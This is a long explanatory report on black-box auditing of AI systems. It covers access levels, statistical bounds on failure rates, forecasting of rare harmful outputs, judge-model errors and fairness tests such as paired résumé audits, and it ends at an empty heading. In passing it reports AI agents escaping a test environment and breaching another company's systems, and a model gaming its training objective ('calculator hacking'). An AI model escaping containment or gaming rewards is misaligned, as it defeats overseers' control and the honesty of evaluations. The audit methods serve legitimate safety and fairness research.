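# Black-box methods for auditing AI systems: what they reveal about function, safety and discrimination, and where they fail

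## What a black-box audit is

In a black-box audit, someone tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to see anything else about it. The auditor may be a university researcher or a regulator, and the system may be anything from a chatbot to a program that ranks job applicants. The evidence is the system's behaviour, meaning how its outputs relate to its inputs.

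The method is older than modern AI. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces it to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. An early case involving a computer system was SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results, and they built their case by collecting examples from those results alone. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

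Definitions of an AI audit have a common core but differ in what else they require. *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book co-written by Metaxa, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, also requires transparent criteria in its *glossary of terms* and uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. For the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors use deep access to non-public information to check a company's safety claims and practices. By that standard, a set of queries is only part of an audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) likewise treats test results as one kind of evidence, alongside logs and documents.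 Most researchers use the word more loosely and call a careful, documented set of queries an audit.

Metaxa points out that an AI auditor usually works from outside, without the consent of the provider (the company or body whose system is under test). A financial auditor, by contrast, can demand a company's records.

### One audit from start to finish

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a simple audit that tested whether large language models, which generate chatbots' text, treat job applicants differently by race.

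The auditors began with a **property** they could measure, the callback gap. This is the percentage of applicants with distinctively white names whom a model would advance to a phone interview, minus the percentage for applicants with distinctively Black names. The gap is zero if names don't affect the model's decisions.

Gao and colleagues then built the **audit set**, the inputs used to reach the verdict. They drew about 6,000 real entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. This gave 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 applications.

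Each **query** contained one application and the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no". The researchers ran the full set on fourteen models from eight providers, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, set to zero. The **outputs** were single words, and the researchers excluded any reply that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

**Scoring** meant counting the pairs in which the two applicants received different decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced 1,396 such pairs. In 953 of those, only the white-named applicant got the callback, and in 443 only the Black-named one did. Pairs with matching decisions don't affect the gap, which is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range plausible given chance variation in sampling) of 1.82 to 2.43.

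The audit found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing fourteen models at once. Gao and colleagues count favouring either group as a failure of equal treatment.

One-word answers are easy to score, but chatbots mostly produce prose, so the auditor needs a rule for scoring it. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots give the kind of legal advice that US courts reserve for licensed lawyers. They turned 65 court cases into scenarios with three requests each and put every request to 23 models three times under each of two jurisdiction conditions, which produced 26,910 responses. Their rubric, which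 follows the judges' reasoning, separates general legal information, which anyone may give, from advice on a person's own situation. An automatic classifier labelled 58.4% of the responses as advice of this second kind. An error in the classifier's scoring would change that figure even if the chatbots' responses stayed the same.

### What auditors want to know

Most black-box audits ask whether a system does its task, whether it can cause harm, or whether it treats groups of people differently.

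Audits of how well a system does its task mostly measure accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting over 14 days in February 2026. The best systems correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about events only hours old. Their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer freely, so the result depended partly on the form of the question.

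An audit for harm looks for outputs that a system should never produce. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) put the same request to four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude refused every variant of the request, while Google's Gemini produced harmful material. Meta's chatbot ended the exchange before any conversation began, and ChatGPT's response was between refusing and complying. In their longer conversations, about one in three attacks ended with the chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it.

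The résumé study belongs to the third group, but the groups overlap. Metaxa's laboratory checked chatbots' answers about abortion law in the 50 US states and found them about 78% accurate on average. Accuracy was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota, and it was generally lower where the law was more restrictive. These errors are failures at the task, and they most affect people in the states with the most restrictions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses a finer division with six targets, one of which is compliance with laws and policies. A legal rule can turn any of the three questions into a compliance question, as it did for Escher and colleagues.

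### Levels of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on what they can access. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, whose title states their own view of query access. The examples below come from an imagined audit of one résumé-screening system.

| Access | What the auditor has | Example |
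|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A choice of inputs and a view of the outputs | Send two résumés that differ only in the name and compare the decisions |
| Grey-box | Queries plus some internal information | See that the probability of "yes" fell from 90% to 60% when the name changed, although both answers were "yes" |
| White-box | The whole model, with the ability to retrain it | Trace which internal signals respond to the name |
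| Outside-the-box | Information on how the system was built and is used | Read the past hiring decisions from which the system learned |

White-box access covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (how the output would change if the weights changed slightly). Outside-the-box access, such as access to a provider's documents, is independent of access to the system itself. An auditor can have the documents without being able to query the system, and the reverse is common.

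"Grey-box" is the least settled of these terms. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean having the material around a model, such as usage logs, hidden instructions and records of tool use, but not the model's weights. A business that builds a service on another company's model has this kind of access. Papers also classify regulators differently. Vadlamani and colleagues list them with grey- or white-box access, which is what regulators can typically obtain. The forensics paper's standard case of black-box access is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident, before the provider cooperates.

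Researchers and civil society groups nearly always have only black-box access. Some providers publish their models' weights, and 17 of the 23 models that Escher and colleagues tested were open-weight, though their audit still used only queries because it studied what users receive. The makers of the leading commercial chatbots keep their weights private. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give the usual reasons, which are trade secrets and the privacy of personal data. Security is also a concern, because even ordinary queries have allowed outsiders to infer a model's characteristics, extract pieces of its training data and train imitations of it, and deeper access would expose more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see far more, but they accept that many details should stay out of public view, partly because criminals could use them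 to defeat a system's safeguards. Vadlamani and colleagues point to competition, which has made companies more secretive about their data and designs.

A provider's terms of service may restrict automated querying, and every auditor has a query budget, the number of inputs the auditor may send. Even auditors invited into a company may not be able to query its models. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

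### The model and the system around it

Chatbot users don't interact with the model alone. The provider adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Filters may block a request or a reply, retrieval software may fetch documents for the model to draw on, and the model may call tools such as web search. Software may also choose which of several models answers. The auditor sees only the final output of this whole system.

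Auditors often use the application programming interface (API) instead of the chatbot interface. Software sends requests to a model through the API with fewer of these layers in between. The choice of interface affects the result. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions through both interfaces to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Across nine standard tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

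Some tests showed much larger differences than the average. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat product. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it slightly in the chat product, so a buyer comparing the two models would have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which version they tested.

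Wang and colleagues then tried to recreate the chat products by adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to their API requests. For the five models with such copies, the average absolute accuracy gap only went from 6.5 points to 6.4, so something else accounts for most of it. The researchers could not rule out that providers run different versions of a model in the chat product and the API.

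More queries may not settle the matter because, as Casper and colleagues note, query access gives no way to study a filter separately from the model behind it. When Meta's chatbot blocked a conversation at the outset, the auditors learned how the product behaves but not how the underlying model would respond in a service without that block. Conversely, the résumé study by Gao and colleagues tested models through APIs with the researchers' own prompt, so the gaps it found describe those models under that prompt. A commercial hiring product built on one of those models, with other instructions and software, could show a different gap or none.

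### Finding a violation and certifying that there is none

Some audits are meant to catch a violation, and others to certify that a system is free of one. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) call the first kind detection audits. The auditor typically samples inputs at random, computes a measure such as a gap between groups, and fails the system if the measure crosses a threshold.

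If a rule forbids an output outright, a single instance proves a violation. When Gemini supplied the harmful content in the test by Steel and colleagues, this showed without statistics that the model could produce it. Claude's refusals in the same test are weaker evidence, because another version of the request might have worked. Godinot and colleagues observe that an auditor relying on queries alone would have to try every possible input to prove that a violation never occurs. That is feasible for a form with 20 yes-or-no fields, which takes about a million queries, but not for ten-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which have 10^40 possible combinations.

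No single output can break a rule about rates, so even detecting a violation requires a sample large enough to separate a pattern from chance. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names overall, yet in 443 pairs it advanced only the Black-named applicant. Anyone who had seen just one of those pairs would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

Certification therefore needs an assumption as well as good outputs. The auditor may assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, and then certify a low failure rate with a margin of error. Or the auditor may assume something about the system. In the framework that Godinot and colleagues study, the provider discloses what type of model it uses and may not later change any answer it gave during the audit. Neither assumption helps much against a failure that depends on a rare condition in the input. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box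 Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that testers who see only outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk when they run too few tests for the condition to come up. If one input in a million triggers the failure, an auditor who sends 10,000 random inputs has about a 99% chance of never seeing it.

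## Estimating how often a system fails from a sample of queries

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that court rules, judicial policies and bar association reports on AI in New York repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has established for legal work. They also call for legal aid programs to track their own error rates. A legal aid office has only black-box access to a commercial model, so it would have to infer the failure rate from the number of bad answers in a sample of queries.

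### From a sample to a margin of error

Suppose an auditor draws m inputs at random from those the system will receive in use and scores each answer as a pass or a failure. The share that fail will differ somewhat from the true failure rate by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses in its own proofs, limits how likely a large difference is:

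P(|observed rate − true rate| > t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2mt²)

Here t is the margin of error and exp is the exponential function. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05, so m must be at least ln(2/0.05) / (2t²), where ln is the natural logarithm. A margin of 2 percentage points (t = 0.02) therefore requires 3.689 / 0.0008, or about 4,600 queries. If 230 of those answers are failures, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%.

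Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries, so a margin of 1 percentage point needs about 18,400. The number of queries doesn't depend on how the system works or how many people use it, which makes the bound convenient for black-box audits. The bound also doesn't account for the failure rate itself, so it overstates the uncertainty when failures are rare. Comparing the failure rates of two groups takes more queries because each rate has its own margin of error.

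The draws must also be independent, and in many audits they aren't. The legal-advice audit by Escher and colleagues collected 26,910 responses, but all of them came from 65 court cases. If each case counts as one observation, the margin for legal requests in general is about 17 points, compared with 0.8 points if each response were a separate random draw. Even the 17-point margin assumes that the 65 cases are a random sample of what people ask.

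### When no test fails

An audit may find no failures. If the true failure rate is e, a random query passes with probability 1 − e, and all m queries pass with probability (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). This bound falls to 5% when em equals ln(20), or about 3. After m clean tests, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m. That limit is 6% after 50 clean tests and 0.3% after 1,000, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 4.3 percentage points for the same 1,000 queries.

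An auditor can use the same reasoning to plan the number of queries. *Fundamental Limits* proves that ln(1/h)/e random queries are enough to meet a failure of rate e at least once with probability 1 − h. A failure that affects one query in a thousand turns up after 1,000 queries on average, but an auditor needs ln(20)/0.001, or 2,996, queries for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

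An auditor needs about 3 million queries to detect a failure that occurs once in a million queries. A system used 100 million times a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures can only rule out failure rates above 0.03%, so the same system could still fail almost 30,000 times a day.

### Looking at results before the test is over

These calculations assume that the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance. But auditors often look at the results as they arrive, follow up on whatever seems weak, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Practitioners often build test sets of only 10 to 50 cases this way, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026).

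An ordinary significance test becomes unreliable if the auditor can stop early. The test computes a p-value, the probability of results at least this bad if the system meets the standard, and fails the system if the p-value is below 5%. If the auditor checks the p-value only once, the test has a 5% chance of failing a system that meets the standard. Checking after every answer raises that chance, because an unlucky run of answers could push the p-value below 5% at any check. With no limit on the number of checks, the test will eventually fail a system that exactly meets the standard.

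Zhou and colleagues replace the p-value with a running bet against the system. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group of inputs that seems likely to fail, such as chemistry questions. The group must make up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in the experiments).
2. Draw a random input from the group and score the system's answer.
3. Multiply the stake by a ratio: the probability of that score if the group is failing, divided by its probability if the system just meets the standard.
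4. If the stake exceeds 20, stop and report a failure. Otherwise, use what the answers have shown so far to pick the next group.

Suppose the standard is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that the system gets only 60% of chemistry questions right. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the true accuracy is 85%, these average out to 1 (0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 2.67), so the auditor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. This holds no matter when the auditor looks or stops, so the procedure is called "anytime-valid". If the accuracy is 60%, the stake tends to grow and usually passes that threshold within a few dozen answers.

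To declare a pass, the auditor uses a second stake, which grows when the groups that the auditor chose do well. The auditor starts this stake only after a set number of tests (40 in the main experiments). Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully declare a pass any earlier, because the auditor might still be about to find a weakness.

A test of the procedure used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated the systems' accuracy, so the right verdict was known. Some of the simulated systems were weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness in advance could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. Among auditors without that knowledge, the most successful one learned which questions to target and adjusted the suspected size of the failure as it went. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a real weakness. No method reported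 a weakness in a system that had none.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human experts in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, above the 83% standard that the researchers set. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 fell below the standard. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without prior information about which they were. It detected the problem more often and with fewer comparisons than the alternatives, except for an auditor that had this information from the start.

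The procedure can't estimate the average failure rate, because the auditor searches for groups on which the system performs poorly. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's search strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. Even then, the pass covers only groups above the minimum size, which is far larger than one query in a million.

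### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If direct sampling would take millions of queries, an auditor might instead extrapolate from the test queries that came closest to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this. A chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and it measures how close the query is to failing even when no failure has occurred.

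The forecaster estimates this probability, p, for every test query and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The forecaster fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer queries. A test set of 1,000 queries reaches only the one-in-a-thousand query, but the forecaster can use the line to estimate the score of the one-in-100,000 query.

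Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

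Most of these experiments needed grey-box access, because the researchers read the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's output probabilities. Repeated querying can replace this, but it requires many samples. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts of whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting the target behavior were right 75% of the time. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones.

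Later tests gave mixed results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful queries and used a random 30% to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the remaining set was little more than twice the size of the sample, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same query in both.

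*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found larger errors on real prompts. The study used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts, the forecasts for four of five measures were too high on average.

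Schwarzer and Niekum explain why a forecast can be far too low. If real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, the highest test scores contain no information about it, so a better formula won't help. Their remedy is to retrain the model until its worst failures follow the line used for the forecast, but a black-box auditor can't retrain the model.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach that needs only queries. A program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, produces variations on them and repeats. If it keeps the most extreme tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in a thousand. With as few as 200 queries, the method estimated the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However,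 a formula assembles the prompts from another model's vocabulary, so they don't resemble what users type. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate failure rates in real use.

### What can make a correct calculation misleading

All the bounds describe only the inputs the auditor sampled and the scores they recorded. If the inputs are unrepresentative or the scores are wrong, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

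Safety tests often use prompts chosen for their difficulty. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared such prompts with ordinary ones at OpenAI. For the ordinary prompts, they took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then checked predictions from both methods against real use after release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the replayed conversations did so 92% of the time.

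Even with realistic prompts, the replay greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training objective. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay environment and the live product, such as how tools behaved. Overall, the replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that each would stay the same as for the previous model. Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversation logs, but Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat conversations gave weaker but still informative predictions.

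Small differences in wording can affect how often a system fails as much as the choice of topic does. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful queries without trying to defeat any safeguards. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, it gave a harmful answer about 0.02% of the time. For the worst of 25 rewrites of that question, the estimated rate was 45%. An audit that tests only one wording per request could miss such failures.

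**Test items seen in training.** A model may do well on a question because its training data included the answer. Suppose a model fails on 20% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. Its measured failure rate will be 14%, and sending more questions from the same test will only narrow the margin of error around 14%. The risk is greatest with published test sets, which can end up in training data. An auditor can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and check whether the model does worse on them. Suzgun and colleagues avoided this problem in their news audit by using same-day reporting, which the models could not have seen in training.

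When a system's answers vary randomly, one answer per query can give a fair estimate of the average failure rate, provided that the auditor uses the same randomness settings as the real product. One answer is much weaker evidence of whether a particular query is safe. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to five open-weight models, first taking one answer per query with randomness turned off and then sampling 10,000 per query with it on. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries in the single try and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 tries. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate in the single try but reached only 63.9% over 10,000, a difference between the models that the single try did not reveal.

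The relevant failure rate depends on the threat. A person who asks once faces the average rate, but someone determined to get a harmful answer can keep asking. The zero-failure rule also applies to repeated tries of one query. If a system refuses the same query 10,000 times in a row, this shows that the chance of a harmful answer on each try is below about 0.03%.

**Errors by judge models.** Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so auditors often use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's outputs. The judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of answers are harmful, and that the judge misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 1.1% of all answers, eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flags will be false.

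This affects how to read OpenAI's results, which GPT-5 Thinking graded. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,800 would report about 35 cases per 100,000 even if the model never misbehaved. Williams and colleagues used the same grading before and after release, so their comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates.

False alarms also accumulate when a judge scores many answers to one query. A judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, scoring 10,000 harmless answers per query, would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries. The judge that Angell and colleagues used probably has a lower false-alarm rate, at least on some models, because it flagged an answer from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of the queries. They still list judge error as a limitation of their estimates.

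An auditor can correct for these errors by having people score a random sample of the same answers. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers and misses a share s of harmful ones, the true rate is (flagged rate − f) / (1 − f − s). In the example above, that is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.1%. The correction is very sensitive to f when failures are rare. Here, estimating f as 0.9% instead of 1% would roughly double the result. Missed failures also weaken the evidence from an audit that finds none. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after m tests with no flagged failures rises from about 3/m to 6/m.

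## Measuring discrimination by comparing groups and matched cases

A system can work well for one group of people and badly for another, and its overall failure rate may not show the difference. To measure discrimination, auditors can compare how the system treats different groups among the people it serves, or they can write artificial cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name.

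### Measures of a gap

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. If a screening tool advances 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the gap is 10 percentage points. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) counts a language model as fair if this gap stays within a tolerance set by whoever commissions the audit.

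The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A tool that advances 4% of men and 3% of women has the same ratio, but the gap between the rates is 1 percentage point instead of 10. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the first tool advances 100 fewer women than men, and the second advances 10 fewer.

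The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The less selective tool rejects 60% of men and 70% of women, a ratio of 0.86, while the more selective tool rejects 96% and 97%, a ratio of 0.99. For each tool, the percentage-point difference between men and women is the same size whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections.

The best-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The guidelines appear in the regulations of the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Both tools above have ratios below 80%. But a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it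 rests on small numbers. An employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is a valid test for the job.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate-impact law, including these guidelines, is unconstitutional. The EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and said the change would not affect how other agencies apply them. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts still advise employers to analyse adverse impact.

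An auditor can calculate the gap and the ratio using only the system's decisions and each person's group. Checking equalized odds also requires true outcomes, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. Under this standard, approval rates must be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. Equality of opportunity, a weaker standard, requires equal rates only among people who would repay.

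A system can meet equalized odds and still have a demographic parity gap. Suppose a lender's system approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, whatever their group. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, the system approves 62% of group A (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%) and 50% of group B. The gap is 12 percentage points, and the ratio of 0.81 only just passes the four-fifths rule. Whether this system is fair depends on which standard applies, which auditors can't determine by querying the system.

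True outcomes are also hard to get. A lender learns whether the borrowers it approved repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. In hiring, the "true" label is often an earlier manager's judgement, which may be biased. For tasks such as detecting hate speech, human raters can label the test inputs, so equalized odds is more practical there.

### How many cases a comparison needs

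An auditor who wants to detect a gap of size d between two rates, p₁ and p₂, can estimate the number of cases needed in each group with this formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, known as the test's power. For a 5-point gap when both rates are near 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 cases per group.

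For the two screening tools above, the auditor would need about 350 applicants per group to detect the difference between 30% and 40%, but about 5,300 to detect the difference between 3% and 4%. The ratio is the same in both cases, so an audit that reports only the ratio doesn't show how much weaker the evidence for the second difference is with the same sample size.

Small samples also produce false alarms. In simulations by Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006, *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*), the rule often signalled adverse impact even though the underlying groups did not differ. Suppose a system selects 30% of applicants from each of two groups in the long run. If an auditor looks at 50 applicants per group, one group's rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. With 1,000 per group, this happens only about once in a thousand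 audits. The auditor should therefore report a confidence interval or significance test along with the ratio.

### Unknown groups and unrepresentative cases

To compare groups, an auditor must know which group each person belongs to. In its guidelines, the EEOC tells employers to keep records of the effects of their selection procedures by race and sex, but an outside auditor usually can't see those records. A proposed rule published in July 2026 would end the requirement to file regular EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organisations give the make-up of their workforces (EEOC, 2026). A chatbot's provider may never have asked users their race.

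Auditors who don't know people's groups often guess them, for example from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make a gap look smaller. If 20% of the people assigned to each group really belong to the other, and the errors are unrelated to the system's decisions, a true gap of 10 points will look like 6, and the auditor will need almost three times as many cases to detect it. But the errors may well be related to the decisions. If a system penalises distinctively Black names, and the auditor identifies Black applicants by those same names, the audit will overstate the average gap because it misses Black applicants whose names aren't distinctive.

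Even with correct group labels, an audit can give the wrong answer if its sample doesn't resemble the system's users. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors who each used part of a collection of online comments to audit how a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, flagged toxic ones. Each auditor estimated the gap between groups, which can range from −1 to 1. The middle 90% of their estimates covered a range of 0.14 when their samples were nearly alike and 1.81 when the samples differed greatly. With the very different samples, many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

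Averaging the auditors' estimates doesn't solve the problem, because it gives an auditor with three comments about one group as much weight as an auditor with 300. Biswas and colleagues instead add up the auditors' raw counts for each group and compute a single gap from the totals. The result is the same as if one auditor had all the comments, but it is correct for the system's users only if the combined comments represent them.

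A correctly measured gap may have several causes. Suppose a tool advances half the applicants for one job and a tenth of those for another, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the tool advances 42% of the men and 18% of the women. The 24-point gap comes entirely from which job people applied for. An auditor could compare men and women within each job, but applicants also differ in education, experience and other ways, and the auditor may not have recorded everything that affects the decision.

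### The paired test

A paired test avoids this problem by holding everything constant except the signal of group membership. The auditor assigns that signal, so there is no missing group data either. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, reported the experiment that most audits of hiring models now follow. They applied for jobs advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers in these steps:

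1. They took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed names and contact details, and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They used the Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and the Chicago ones for Boston, and swapped in local schools and employers.
2. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were much more common among one race than the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many people did not associate with the expected race.
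3. For each advertisement, they usually chose two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés. They gave a distinctively Black name to one of each at random and distinctively white names to the others.
4. They recorded which applicants employers called or emailed to arrange an interview.

The researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements. Applicants with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67. A higher-quality résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names, an increase that could be due to chance.

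The four résumés sent to one employer differed from each other because an employer would have noticed copies. The comparison was still fair because names were assigned to the résumés at random. An auditor of a language model can control the comparison more tightly. The model handles each API request separately, so the auditor can send the same résumé twice and change only the name.

Identical pairs also reduce the number of cases needed, because differences in qualifications no longer add noise. The audit by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both applicants got the same decision. If b pairs favour one group and c pairs favour the other, the test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with 953 and 443 such pairs, the statistic is about 186.

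In the same audit, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different decisions in 15% of pairs, more than any other model released since 2024. Even with that much disagreement, an auditor would need fewer than 500 pairs to detect a 5-point gap with 80% power. An unpaired comparison would need 1,570 people per group if about half of them received favorable decisions.

Llama's decisions differed in 3,643 pairs. Only about 720 more of those pairs favoured the Black name than the white one, which produced the 3-point gap, and the rest cancelled out. Changing the name therefore affected individual applicants much more often than the gap suggests, but often in a way that did not follow race.

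### Conflicting results from language models

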